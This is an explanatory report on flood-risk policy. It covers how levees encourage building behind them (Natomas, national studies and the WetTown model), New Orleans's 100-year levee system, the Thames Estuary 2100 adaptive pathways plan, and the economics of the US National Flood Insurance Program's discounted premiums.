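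Sacramento started repairs before any federal money arrived, using state funds and a local tax that cost the average homeowner about $75 a year, according to the Californian public broadcaster KQED. New homes spread that bill over more people, so the city has a financial reason to want growth, even though growth would make a levee failure worse. FEMA relaxed its restrictions in 2015, after the local flood agency had improved 18 miles of levee. By then the city had over 1,000 applications to build, according to CBS News' *After 7 Years, Natomas Construction Ready To Resume*. Building restarted more slowly than officials expected, but the Sacramento Bee's *Natomas loses its housing mojo as developers hesitate to build* (2017) put Natomas's population at 100,000. It had been about 31,000 in the early 1990s.

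Multiplying the yearly chance of failure by the number of residents gives a crude measure of the risk, because a breach would fill the basin to a similar depth in any flood. The table assumes that the levees perform exactly as rated and that a failure floods every resident. Its last row uses a 1993 forecast that full development would add 170,000 people.

| Level of protection | Residents | Average number flooded per year |
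|---|---|---|
| 40-year flood | 31,000 | 775 |
| 100-year flood | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 200-year flood | 100,000 | 500 |
| 200-year flood, basin fully developed | 201,000 | 1,005 |

On these figures, growth in the basin would have more than cancelled the benefit of raising protection from the 40-year to the 100-year level. Raising it to the 200-year level would cut the risk below its original level only if the basin stops growing well short of the 1993 forecast.

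### How much building do levees cause?

Natomas is minutes from the centre of a growing city, so it might have been developed even without better levees. To find out how levees usually affect development, researchers have to compare places that got them with places that didn't, or the same places before and after.

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest study. It combines a national database of thousands of levee systems with about 70 years of annual land-use data to compare how fast urban land spread before and after each levee was built, both on the floodplain behind the levee and in the surrounding county. Urban growth accelerated by 62% behind the levees and by 29% across the counties, so growth behind the levees was about a quarter faster than if it had only matched the county's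 acceleration (1.62 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.26). The effect was stronger in the central and western states, and in some counties growth slowed after the levee was built.

Levees may not have caused all of that quarter, since officials are more likely to build them where they already expect a town to expand. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, tried to account for this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in housebuilding in newly protected areas with the change over the same period in unprotected ones. This removes any steady difference between the two groups. They estimated that new levees raised the rate of housebuilding by more than 50%, and that the effect lasted decades but weakened over time. The estimate can still be too high if levees are built just as a boom that would have happened anyway begins.

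Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, followed neighbourhoods on either side of levee boundaries for eight decades after the Flood Control Act of 1936. House prices rose on the protected side and the Black share of the population fell, but the estimated change in population density was positive or negative depending on how they set up the analysis. Where there is little room to build, a levee may mainly raise the price of existing land.

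There is also some direct evidence on whether levees make people less cautious. *Levees* (Vinnakota and Ziff, 2023) studied flood insurance in 195 towns and cities with parts behind 165 levees. It compared places that had just got a levee with places that would get one at least four years later. The share of homes with flood insurance fell by 1.6 percentage points from 8%, a drop of about 20%, and households spent $1.9 billion less on insurance in total. The true fall in the share of insured homes could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to about 3 points.

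People seem to have dropped their insurance in response to the levee itself. A levee changes insurance prices and requirements only after FEMA accredits it, often some years later, and Vinnakota and Ziff found no further clear change in take-up at that point. People who dropped their policies may have weighed the risk correctly, because the levee had made floods less likely. The 8% figure may be more worrying than the fall, since it means that most households had no cover even before the levee.

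### A model of a town and its river

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, modelled the levee effect with a set of equations. They invented a settlement, WetTown, and tracked its size (G), distance from the river (D), levee height (H) and memory of past floods (M).

When the river rises to a height W above its banks, the share of the town that the flood destroys is

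F = 1 − exp(−(W + ξH) / (αD)) if W + ξH > H, and otherwise F = 0

ξ is the rise in water level that the levee causes, as a share of the levee's height, and α reflects the slope of the land and the town's resilience. The researchers set ξ at 0.5 and α at 0.01. With ξ at 0.5, a 10-metre levee raises every high water by 5 metres, so it keeps out only floods that would have been below 5 metres without it.

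Without a levee, a 4-metre flood destroys 18% of a hypothetical town 2,000 metres from the river, and a 6-metre flood destroys 26%. With a 10-metre levee, the 4-metre flood does no damage, but the 6-metre flood reaches 11 metres, flows over the top and destroys 42% of the town. If the town has meanwhile moved to 1,000 metres from the river, that flood destroys 67% of it.

After a flood, the town may raise its levee by

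R = ε(W + ξH − H)

The term in brackets is the amount by which the water overtopped the levee, and ε is a safety factor of 1.1. The town does the work only if the damage, FG, exceeds the cost, γR√G, and the town can still afford it. Here γ is the unit cost, and √G represents the length of the edge that needs protecting. Old levees also wear down at a steady rate.

Between floods, the town's size and position change as follows:

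dG/dt = ρ(1 − D/λ₁)G

dD/dt = (M − D/λ₂) × φ/√G

The town grows by up to 2% a year (ρ) when it is close to the river, because the river brings trade, and stops growing at 5,000 metres from it (λ₁). It moves away from the water while memories of flooding are strong and gradually moves back as they fade. λ₂ sets how much distance people want after a flood, and φ sets how quickly they can rebuild elsewhere. A large town moves more slowly than a small one. Each flood shrinks the town by the damage plus any spending on the levee.

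Memory fades between floods according to

dM/dt = −μM

With μ at 0.05 a year, it halves in about 14 years. Each flood adds F to it, but only half that if the town raises its levee, because the work reassures people.

Di Baldassarre and colleagues ran WetTown through the same 2,000 years of high water at three levee costs. When levees were too expensive to build, every high water flooded the town, but the damage was moderate and the town settled at a fairly stable distance from the river. When levees were cheap, the town built them after its first flood and moved towards the river. It then avoided many floods but suffered rare catastrophes. At the middle cost, the town switched from the first pattern to the second in about year 700, when it could first afford a levee.

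Whether the levees were worth it depended on how long they lasted. The town with cheap levees grew the least when they lost about half their height in 200 years, but it grew the most when they lost only about 5%, even though its worst floods were more severe. So levees can be worthwhile even in a model designed around the levee effect.

The model makes strong assumptions. People in WetTown learn about risk only by being flooded, which has some support from a survey of 400 residents of flood-prone areas, where 90% named past experience as the main source of their awareness and only 5% mentioned official information. But WetTown has no flood maps, zoning or insurance, and the model treats its inhabitants as a single group, so nobody can profit at a neighbour's expense. The result in the example above also depends heavily on the value of ξ. Di Baldassarre and colleagues call the model an "educated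 hypothesis" and not a tool for predicting what will happen in a particular place. They point to Occhiobello, a town on the Po in Italy, where population and levees rose together until a levee failed in 1951, and where both then rose again. The resemblance to the model is striking, but one town that they chose as an illustration is a weak test of it.

### When a larger loss is worth bearing

Building behind a levee can be worthwhile even if it increases flood losses. In the worked example, each new home behind the levee adds $2,000 a year to expected damage. The move is still worthwhile if the family gains more than that by living there, perhaps through cheaper land or a shorter journey to work. White's own aim of using the floodplain effectively allows for this. Sacramento's planners made a similar case for Natomas, arguing that homes near the centre, with light rail, would reduce driving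 and air pollution.

The argument works best when the people who gain also pay the $2,000. Nicholas Pinter, who co-wrote the river gauge study, told CapRadio, Sacramento's public radio station, that this was not so in Natomas. In his view, developers profited and the city gained tax revenue, while residents and taxpayers across the state and country bore the long-term risk. He thinks levees are appropriate for protecting dense, valuable districts that already exist, such as downtown Sacramento, but not for attracting new ones. An average is also a poor guide to deaths, or to whether a town could recover from losing everything at once, as much of New Orleans had to do after 2005. AGU's *Disparities in who dwells behind US levees* (2023) reports that disadvantaged groups are more likely than others to live behind levees.

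Ouazad and Kahn reach a view close to Pinter's using simulations, in which the best levees protect dense areas near the city centre and avoid encouraging sprawl. But a government has trouble sticking to that plan. They quote an example from the economists Kydland and Prescott, who argued in 1977 that nobody would build on a floodplain if they believed the government would never protect it. Once the houses are there, though, protecting them is sensible, and builders know this in advance, so the lock-in starts before the first house goes up. In the simulations, a government that could commit to a plan built some levees and let them gradually wear out. A government that could not commit built a substantially larger system, and three to four times as many people moved onto the floodplain.

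### What changed after the 1970s

Ding, Lin and colleagues found that the levee effect reversed from the late 1970s, and they suggest that laws and regulations were responsible. The timing fits, since the national flood insurance programme began in 1968 and in 1973 Congress required insurance for many mortgages in mapped floodplains. But timing alone is weak evidence. The best sites behind levees may already have been full by then, and Georgic and Klaiber found that the effect weakens with age, which would produce some slowdown under any set of rules.

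The regulations also have a gap where the levee effect should be strongest. FEMA requires raised floors and insurance in the 100-year floodplain, but land behind a levee certified to the 100-year standard no longer counts as part of it. Only about 17% of the levees in the national database are accredited, so the rules can still restrain building behind most of the others. This may explain why the national trend improved while Natomas boomed.

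Natomas shows that rules can stop construction when they apply. Its building boom followed certification, and housebuilding stopped when the government withdrew certification, although the housing crash would have slowed it in 2008 anyway. But the rules are all or nothing, so they give a city a strong reason to reach the 100-year standard and little reason to exceed it. The National Academies' committee anticipated this problem and recommended that flood maps show the residual risk behind the Natomas levees, with suitable requirements for building design and insurance.

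National figures, which cover floodplains with and without levees, are mildly encouraging. Builders added about 850,000 homes on floodplains between 2001 and 2019, The Hill reports, but only about a quarter of communities had expanded there more than researchers would expect given the hazard. About three-quarters of local governments limit such building in some way. Miyuki Hino, one of the researchers, says in Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) that avoiding floodplains "is doable, and we can do even more of it". However, The Hill also cites a 2023 study that found more floodplain development in communities taking part in FEMA's risk-reduction programmes. The programmes may encourage building, or places under pressure to build may just be more likely to join.

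Floodplain rules can also shift construction to just outside the floodplain boundary. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (2024), published in PLOS One, mapped developed land in 2,330 counties. In 2019 the strip within 250 metres outside the boundary held 24% of all developed land. About 15% of the strip was developed, compared with 6% of the floodplain itself. Floods can extend past the boundary, so many buildings in the strip face a real risk but aren't covered by the floodplain rules.

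It is less clear that the floodplain boundary caused the building. Many towns grew up beside rivers long before anyone mapped the floodplain, and their centres would often fall just outside it. From 2001 to 2019, developed land in the strip just outside the boundary grew by 18%, about the same as in the zones further away (17% to 20%). If the boundary were attracting builders, development in the strip should have grown faster than in those zones. Growth inside the floodplain was lower, at 13%, which fits with the rules discouraging building there. However, the same study projects faster growth inside the floodplain than outside by 2060.

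California now sets a higher standard than the federal one. Cities in the Sacramento area may not approve new development without protection against a 200-year flood, or adequate progress towards it, according to the California Senate's *Sacramento Flood Control Authorization Act*. Protection at that level would reduce the chance of at least one larger flood during a 30-year mortgage from about 26% to 14%. The deadline for Natomas was 2025. With some of the work unfinished, the city and county backed a bill to extend the deadline to 2030. Without the extension, a hospital and other projects would probably face delays, according to the Senate's summary. The bill became law in October 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB639* (2025).

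CBS News' *Natomas flood upgrades continue as residents face changing insurance rates* reports that work on the Natomas levees was still under way in November 2026, and that the district that runs them said it was confident in their strength. Any rating also depends on upkeep. CalMatters' *Vital Central Valley flood control levees are poorly maintained, state watchdog finds* (2026) reports that a month earlier, the state auditor had found that nearly a third of the local agencies responsible for levees in parts of the Central Valley, the region around Sacramento, were doing "unacceptable routine maintenance", in some cases for years.

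## New Orleans and the Thames estuary: a fixed standard and a revisable plan

After Hurricane Katrina flooded much of New Orleans on 29 August 2005, the 100-year standard that started and stopped housebuilding in Natomas also set the height of the levees around the city. The hurricane's storm surge, the seawater that its winds drove ashore, had broken through the old defences in at least six places. Grist, an environmental news outlet, estimates that the disaster killed almost 1,400 people and cost more than $150 billion. The Army Corps of Engineers had made serious mistakes in the flood walls along the city's drainage canals, and even the levees it had built correctly to the east were too low.

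London faces storm surges too, from the North Sea. Its planners work to a stricter standard than those in New Orleans, and they have a written procedure for changing the dates and even the type of future defences as the sea rises.

### Why New Orleans got 100-year protection

Frank (2025) reports in *Shrinking post-Katrina levees need $1B in upgrades* that Congress told the Corps to strengthen the levees "to achieve certification required for participation" in the federal flood insurance programme. Davis (2025) writes in *Twenty years after Hurricane Katrina and the failures of the federal levees* that Congress chose the 100-year level so that people could insure their property and borrow against it, although Congress did not think that level was enough.

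Congress also authorized a study of protection against a 200-year storm. Ryan Foster, engineering director of the regional authority that runs the levees, told Frank that the Bush administration balked at the price and that 100-year protection "was what they could get". Speed also mattered, because the Corps had until June 2011 to finish most of the work and its large projects can take decades.

The city's nominal level of protection fell. Davis gives the old system's target as a 250-year storm in one passage and a 200-year storm in another, and reports that the Corps took its new instructions to mean that Congress had lowered the authorized level. Davis sees a strong argument that the 200-year authorization still stands, and wants protection raised to the 500-year level in the city's master plan. But Davis also counts the change as progress, because the Corps replaced a high target it had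 little confidence of meeting with a lower one it could meet. That seems right, since the walls that broke in 2005 had a higher nominal rating than the current ones.

The lower target still leaves a lot of risk. If the Corps holds the system at exactly the 100-year level until 2073, the date it now plans for, the chance of at least one larger surge in those 47 years is about 38%. At the 200-year level it would be 21%, and at the 500-year level 9%. A larger surge would not necessarily cause another disaster like Katrina, because a wall that stays up while water spills over it lets in much less than a wall that collapses. The Corps laid concrete pads 20 feet wide behind some of the new walls to stop spilling water from washing out the soil that supports them.

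### What the new system has achieved

The system cost $14.6 billion and has 350 miles of levees and flood walls. Its centrepiece is a 1.8-mile surge barrier on the east side, where Katrina's surge had overtopped the old levees. The Corps built new walls and huge pump stations on the drainage canals whose walls had failed, and closed a shipping channel that had funnelled Katrina's surge inland. It completed the main parts by 2012 and the rest by 2018.

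Hurricane Isaac pushed nine feet of surge against the system in 2012, and Hurricane Ida hit the area in 2021. In both storms the barriers kept out the Gulf and the pumps kept rainwater from flooding the city, according to Grist. Sandy Rosenthal, a campaigner who exposed the Corps' earlier design errors, said that in Ida the system "passed the ultimate test". Davis, writing four years after Ida, thinks it will take a storm more like Katrina to prove that the system works. The two storms are good evidence that the gates and pumps work, but weaker evidence about how they would handle a 100-year surge. Andy Horowitz, a historian of Katrina, told Grist that several storms well beyond the system's design capacity have hit the Gulf Coast since 2005, and that only luck kept them away from New Orleans.

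Residents and businesses came back, but the city's population of about 365,000 has not grown since 2012, so New Orleans has not had a boom like the one that followed certification in Natomas. The system also protects less against rain, which Davis considers the greater threat. Engineers rate the city's surge defences for storms expected once in a hundred years, but its drainage can handle only rain expected more than once a decade.

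### What ties the city to its levees

The levees are sinking because the soft soil compresses under their weight and people have pumped water, oil and gas from below it. Grist reports that some sections settle by almost two inches a year, faster than the Corps projected. The sea is also rising, which increases the height needed to stop a 100-year surge. Ed Link, an engineer who helped lead the official investigation of the 2005 failures, said the designers had allowed for both sinking and sea-level rise, but not enough.

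The Corps designed the system to last until 2057 if the earth levees were raised every few years. To keep 100-year protection until 2073, it wants to raise 50 miles of levee, replace a mile of flood wall and add another 2.2 miles, for $1.1 billion. That is about 8% of the original price, or roughly $1,100 for each of the million people behind the levees, spread over nearly five decades. Raising the levees is the obvious choice because any city-scale alternative would cost far more, and it will probably look just as obvious in 2073, when the sea will be higher and the ground lower.

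Local bodies find the bills harder to pay than that comparison suggests. The federal government paid the full cost of construction because Congress classed the work as a repair, but it handed the finished system to local authorities to run. In 2013 The Lens, a New Orleans news site, reported that the agency responsible for upkeep could not afford the $34 million a year it needed. In April 2025 the Corps and the authority on the east bank of the Mississippi agreed to spend $4.6 million on designing improvements, with the authority paying $1.6 million, or 35%. If they split $1.1 billion of construction the same way, local and state bodies will have to pay about $385 million.

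Routine maintenance has suffered too. The Corps told Grist in 2025 that it had no money to inspect the levees that year or the next. Louisiana's governor cut spending on jobs such as mowing the levees and sought more control over the authority's board, and three members resigned. The Lens reported corrosion in the big lakefront pumps. It also reported that the buried steel under some flood walls had probably corroded, because the Corps had coated only a fraction of that steel to protect it.

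A lapse would be expensive because of the insurance rule that shaped the system. Frank reports that if protection falls below the 100-year level, current federal policy would make the area ineligible for federal flood insurance, which could affect hundreds of thousands of owners. In Jefferson Parish, just west of the city, 74% of homes have this insurance, compared with less than 4% nationally. The rule is all or nothing, as in Natomas, so a levee that stops only a 95-year surge fails.

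This lock-in is unusually strict, and it does some good. The Corps called a failure to upgrade the levees an "unrealistic scenario" because Congress requires it to maintain the 100-year level. Few public works have such a strong guarantee that somebody will keep asking for maintenance money. But the rule gives officials no comparable reason to spend on defences that do not count towards certification. In 2025, after opposition from oyster fishermen, the governor cancelled a $3 billion project to divert river sediment and build 30,000 acres of wetland, which would have slowed hurricanes.

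The next round of lifts is moving slowly. On 21 May 2026 the Corps and its state and local partners agreed to start designing them for the west bank of the river, where about 257,000 people live behind the levees. The Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority's *USACE, CPRA Sign Design Agreement for West Bank and Vicinity* (2026) gives 2029 as the likely date of the first construction contract. Congress had authorized the work in 2022, with the federal government paying 65%. A section that sinks two inches a year would lose 14 inches between 2022 and 2029 unless somebody raised it.

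### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. After a flood in 1953, the government spent years choosing a site and a design, and the barrier came into operation in 1982. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, closes it when a forecast tide would spill over the walls upstream. The barrier works with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and eight other major barriers and gates. Together they protect central London against a storm tide with a 1-in-1,000 chance in any year. Over 47 years, the chance of a larger tide is about 5%, compared with a 38% chance of exceeding the 100-year standard in New Orleans.

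The Environment Agency and its partners published a plan for the estuary in 2012 that runs to the end of the century. They check ten indicators every five years and revise the whole plan every ten years. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists the indicators, which include sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of people on the floodplain, the number of barrier closures and public attitudes to flood risk. After a review, the agency can move a deadline, revise a recommendation or switch to a different sequence of defences. It generally keeps the planned wall heights and changes the dates by which the walls must reach them.

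The first full revision came in 2023. The table compares its deadlines with the originals.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

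The second row is an example of an indicator. Engineers need time between closures to maintain the barrier, so the agency wants no more than 50 closures a year on average. Higher walls upstream let the agency leave the gates open on more tides. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh describe a model that simulates many possible futures, with different sea levels, tidal cycles, storm surges and river flows, and counts the closures in each. Because of the results, the agency decided to bring forward the first raising of London's walls by 15 years.

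The Environment Agency has not yet decided on a barrier. In 2012 it favoured either upgrading the existing one or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the options had moved closer together, and *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* commits the agency to keeping all seven open and reassessing them by 2030. The options include four areas of marsh that could store floodwater, and barriers with a second set of gates and locks for ships.

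To keep so many options open, the Environment Agency needs rights to land for every option until it picks one, in an estuary where land is in great demand. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* marks out four square kilometres at Long Reach and seven at Gravesend Reach as areas of interest, which the agency hopes to narrow down. The agency also intends to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, which will raise the risk for residents in parts of west London, though it promises to work with communities there on other protection. In the marshes of the outer estuary, it will mostly keep defences at their present height and accept more frequent flooding, because few properties stand there.

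### How adaptive pathways work

Planners call this approach adaptive pathways. It emerged in the Netherlands, where new climate scenarios had forced officials to change regulations and update plans they had already made, according to Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*. Dutch researchers wanted plans that depended less on any one forecast. They started asking how much sea level rise a defence could take, and only then when that might happen. British researchers reached a similar idea while working on uncertain sea levels. In outline, the method goes like this:

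1. Set the standard that the defence must meet, such as the 1-in-1,000 storm tide in central London.
2. Find the conditions in which the present defence would no longer meet it, such as a certain rise in the sea.
3. List the measures that could come next, the conditions each could handle and the time each takes to build.
4. Join the measures into sequences, called pathways, and check which early choices would rule out later ones. Houses on the site of a future barrier would do so.
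5. Choose a trigger, which is an observation that tells officials to start on the next measure.
6. Take the first steps on a flexible pathway, watch the indicators and revise the plan.

The trigger has to come early enough to allow for building time. If the sea rises at a steady rate,

trigger level = limit of the defence − (yearly rise × years needed to build)

Suppose a wall can take another 30 centimetres of sea level rise. At Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, the sea rose by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, the trigger for starting a measure that takes 10 years to build is a rise of 26.4 centimetres, about 73 years away. For a measure that takes 30 years, the trigger is 19.2 centimetres, about 53 years away. But if the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, the city has to start the 30-year measure today. Waiting for better information therefore works well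 for raising a wall but much less well for building a giant barrier.

### What waiting is worth

Imagine that a city can build a high wall now for 100, in any unit of money. Or it can build a lower wall on strong foundations for 70, and raise it later for 50 if the sea rises enough to require it. If the chance of needing the raise is p, the expected cost of the lower wall is

70 + 50p

This is less than 100 when p, the chance of needing the raise, is below 0.6, so the lower wall is then cheaper on average. The city could still need the raise and pay 120.

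The strong foundations are worth paying for separately. Suppose an ordinary low wall costs 60, but its foundations can't carry any more height, so a city that needed a higher wall would have to start again and spend 100. The ordinary wall's expected cost is 60 + 100p. It is the cheapest choice if p is below 20%, the low wall with strong foundations is cheapest between 20% and 60%, and the high wall is cheapest above 60%.

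Discounting, which gives less weight to later costs, favours waiting. At 3% a year, a payment of 50 in 30 years' time counts as about 21 today. The lower wall then costs at most 91, even if the city is certain to need the raise. At that rate, if the raise is more than about 17 years away, the lower wall is cheaper however likely the city is to need it.

This assumes that the city will learn in time whether it needs the raise, and will then build it. Suppose p is 40%, so that without discounting the lower wall costs 90 on average and saves 10. Suppose also that a flood would cost 500, which is cautious, since Katrina did more than ten times as much damage as the new system cost. If there is a 5% chance that delay will lead to such a flood when the raise is needed, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.05 × 500 = 10, which cancels the saving. The chance could easily be about that high. It is roughly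 4.8% for a city that is ten years late half the time, with a wall that by then stops only a 100-year flood.

The Corps also used this reasoning in New Orleans, so the two cities' approaches partly overlap. It gave the concrete structures spare height from the start and left the earth levees to be raised later. But New Orleans has no comparable schedule for reconsidering the standard itself. Officials raise the levees to stay at the 100-year level, and any higher standard depends on Congress.

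### Late triggers and a commitment to stay

A trigger does nothing if officials ignore it or cannot pay for the next step. Haasnoot and colleagues, who reviewed 238 papers on adaptive pathways, say governments still need to address long-term planning and funding. The Thames plan has both problems. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because the defences are wearing out faster than expected. The agency admits that the main government grant will not cover this, and it promised to produce a strategy by 2025 for filling the gap.

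The agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) on 6 August 2026. Later that month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a report in the Financial Times that senior agency officials now think the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, up to 20 years early, because they have used it more than they expected. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion, more than the published estimate for the entire plan, and could take 30 years to build. If it did take that long, work would have to start between 2020 and 2030, yet the official deadline for choosing an option is 2040. The agency replied that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier. It had already said that a decision might come before 2040, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*

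The same officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035, but the raised upstream walls that would reduce closures need not be ready until 2050. The barrier has closed that often once, in 2013–14, so a single bad year is manageable, but under the plan, 50 a year is the most it can sustain on average. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some people in the agency doubt it can get the walls raised at all, because so many landowners would have to take part.

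The Thames plan's indicators led to the 2065 deadline being brought forward to 2050, which might never have happened under a plan with fixed dates. But changing a date costs almost nothing, and the plan has yet to face the harder test, because most of the expensive building is still to come. A lapse in New Orleans would threaten people's insurance, so officials there have a strong reason to act, while the Thames agency can postpone a deadline without any comparable penalty. Even with that pressure, the first contract for the west bank lifts in New Orleans will come seven years after Congress authorized them.

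A revisable plan can also commit a city to staying where it is. All seven Thames options keep the sea out of central London. Whichever option is chosen, the agency expects London to need a barrier with a second set of gates and locks by 2120, and perhaps, much later, a permanently closed barrage. Between 2009 and 2021, the plan area's population rose by 14% and its number of homes by 17%. The agency has opposed ground-floor homes near the barrier, and Greenwich Council's draft plan now proposes taller buildings there. This makes each home safer, but it may also put more people on the floodplain.

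For London, staying is easy to justify for now. The defences protect homes worth £321 billion, as well as other property. Even if a new barrier added £20 billion to the £16.2 billion plan, the total would be about 11% of the value of the homes. The case is weaker in New Orleans, where the ground is sinking faster and the standard of protection is lower, but the next levee lifts are cheap compared with moving a million people. In both places, this comparison will tend to favour more defences as long as the next round costs less than leaving. A pathways plan could counter this tendency by including a trigger for managed retreat, such as a sea level at which the city would stop approving new homes in its lowest districts. None of the seven options for the Thames includes such a trigger.

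## The US National Flood Insurance Program: cheap cover in dangerous places

The 100-year standard for New Orleans's levees comes from the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), the main source of flood cover for American homes. Unlike levees, insurance affects flood losses only through people's choices, such as where to live, how to build and whether to return after a flood. The NFIP makes towns build more safely, which tends to reduce losses, but for decades it has also charged many owners of risky houses much less than it costs to insure them, which tends to increase losses.

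### The 1968 bargain

Standard homeowners' policies in the United States exclude floods. In 1968 Congress found that private insurers could not offer flood cover on reasonable terms by themselves, and that federal relief after floods was a growing burden. It let residents buy federal flood insurance only if their town controlled building on its floodplain. If the town refused, they might also struggle to get federal disaster aid.

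The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025) explains that a participating town must adopt FEMA's flood map and require permits for construction in the 100-year floodplain. The lowest floor of a new home there must be at or above the height of the 100-year flood. These standards have legal force only because towns and states enact them, and enforcement is patchy. Reviews for FEMA estimated that 70% to 85% of communities comply, and that 58% to 70% of buildings fully meet the standards.

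Even so, FEMA estimates that the standards prevent almost $2.4 billion of flood damage a year. That figure seems to leave out damage to homes that nobody would have built without federal insurance, so it may overstate the programme's benefit. *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties*, a statement to Congress (Horn, 2026), reports that 22,745 communities had joined by March 2026.

### Old discounts and repeated claims

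Congress told FEMA to charge less for buildings older than the town's first flood map. This was partly fair, because the owners had built before anyone mapped the danger. FEMA also "grandfathered" some properties, so that if a new map showed a house was at greater risk, the owner could keep the rate from the old map and other policyholders made up the difference. This protected people who had followed the rules in force at the time, but their premiums didn't reflect the increased risk.

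The discount for older buildings mainly made it cheaper to stay in an old house on a mapped floodplain and repair it after each flood. It did not directly reward anyone for building a new house there. Horn notes that Congress never gave FEMA money to cover its discounts.

FEMA has several definitions of a "repetitive loss" property. The broadest covers any insured building with two floods in ten years that each led to a claim payment of at least $1,000. *Flood Risk Mitigation* (Cackley, 2026) gave Congress the latest figures from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Repetitive-loss properties that nobody has raised, moved or otherwise protected account for about 2.5% of NFIP policies. By a separate measure, properties with two or more losses have received 48% of the money paid in claims.

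The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that 2.5% of policies cause 48% of the cost. The 2.5% is a share of current policies, 112,640 out of 4.58 million. The 48% is a share of past payments up to December 2021, which can include payments on houses that FEMA has since paid to demolish or raise, and on houses whose owners no longer have insurance. Joel Scata of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gave a narrower comparison at the same hearing. According to EESI, a policy institute in Washington, he said that the worst cases, "severe" repetitive-loss properties, make up 1% of the programme's membership but over 10% of its claim payouts. Cackley points out that owners of repeatedly flooded houses also probably pay higher premiums than average.

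The number of unprotected repetitive-loss properties, insured or not, rose from about 131,000 in 2009 to 227,000 in 2026. That increase is more than seven times the 12,972 such properties that FEMA's grants protected between 1989 and 2025, mostly by paying to raise them or buy them out.

### The debt

Before 2005 the NFIP mostly covered its own costs. It owed $917 million in 1997 and had repaid the debt by 2003. After Katrina and the other hurricanes of 2005, it borrowed $16.6 billion from the Treasury in one financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026).

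GAO puts the NFIP's borrowing since 2005 at about $38.5 billion. This matches the $22.5 billion the programme still owes plus the $16 billion Congress cancelled in 2017, so the figure appears to leave out loans the NFIP has repaid. Interest costs about $619 million a year, roughly 13% of the $4.6 billion policyholders pay in. Taxpayers bore the cost of the cancelled debt, but policyholders are responsible for the rest.

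Congress designed the NFIP to borrow after extreme floods instead of holding a huge reserve, so a year like 2005 could have put it in debt even if premiums had been fair. The size of the debt therefore doesn't prove that premiums were too low, but fair premiums would have given the programme a better chance of repaying its loans. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the programme's income fell short of its expected costs by $0.7 billion a year, before interest. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2023) attributes the debt largely to the discounts that Congress required.

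GAO thinks the programme is unlikely ever to repay the debt as it stands. Repaying it over 30 years, while also covering the shortfall from discounts, would take about $1.9 billion a year. That would mean a 60% surcharge on every policy in the first year, which might drive customers away and leave fewer to pay it.

### How a discount becomes part of the house price

Suppose a fair premium for a house is $3,000 a year, but the NFIP charges $1,000. Whoever owns the house saves $2,000 a year. At 5% interest, a person would need $40,000 in the bank to earn that much:

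$2,000 ÷ 0.05 = $40,000

So a buyer who expects the discount to last forever might pay up to $40,000 more for the house. The benefit goes to the person who owned the house when the discount began. The next owner gets cheap insurance but a bigger mortgage, and is no better off. If Congress later ends the discount, that second owner takes the loss.

The real effect on prices is probably smaller, because some buyers skip insurance and others may expect the discount to end. But a gradual phase-out gives the owner only limited protection. Federal law limits most yearly premium increases for a main home to 18%. The table shows what happens to the example house if its premium rises by that maximum every year.

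| Year | Premium | Remaining discount | Value today of that year's discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,180 | $1,820 | $1,733 |
| 2 | $1,392 | $1,608 | $1,458 |
| 3 | $1,643 | $1,357 | $1,172 |
| 4 | $1,939 | $1,061 | $873 |
| 5 | $2,288 | $712 | $558 |
| 6 | $2,700 | $300 | $224 |
| 7 | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |

The remaining discounts are worth about $6,000 today, compared with $40,000 for a permanent discount. The owner still loses about $34,000, either through higher premiums or through a lower price when they sell. The cap mainly prevents a sudden jump in the bill.

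This helps explain why reform stalls. Each owner who would lose from it knows roughly how much, while the savings are spread thinly over taxpayers and other policyholders. Some owners face much steeper increases than this one. At the end of 2022, GAO found that 9% of policyholders would eventually need to pay more than four times their current premium.

### Risk Rating 2.0

Congress began phasing out the discounts in 2012. The biggest change was a new pricing method called Risk Rating 2.0, which FEMA began using in October 2021 and had fully introduced by April 2023. It estimates risk from the specific features of each building, while the old method relied on a few broad characteristics, such as a property's flood zone.

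About a third of policyholders were paying the full price for their risk by the end of 2022, and many of them had had their premiums cut. The old rates had evidently overcharged some people in safer houses. Everyone else needed an increase, with some of the largest along the Gulf Coast. The median premium was $689 a year, and GAO estimated it would have to reach $1,288.

Because of the caps, GAO expected it to take until 2037 for 95% of policies to reach the full price. By then the discounts would have cost the programme about $27 billion. GAO's main complaint was that this cost doesn't appear in the federal budget, so Congress notices it only when a disaster forces the NFIP to borrow. The caps also help people who could afford to pay more, and they make it hard for private insurers to compete.

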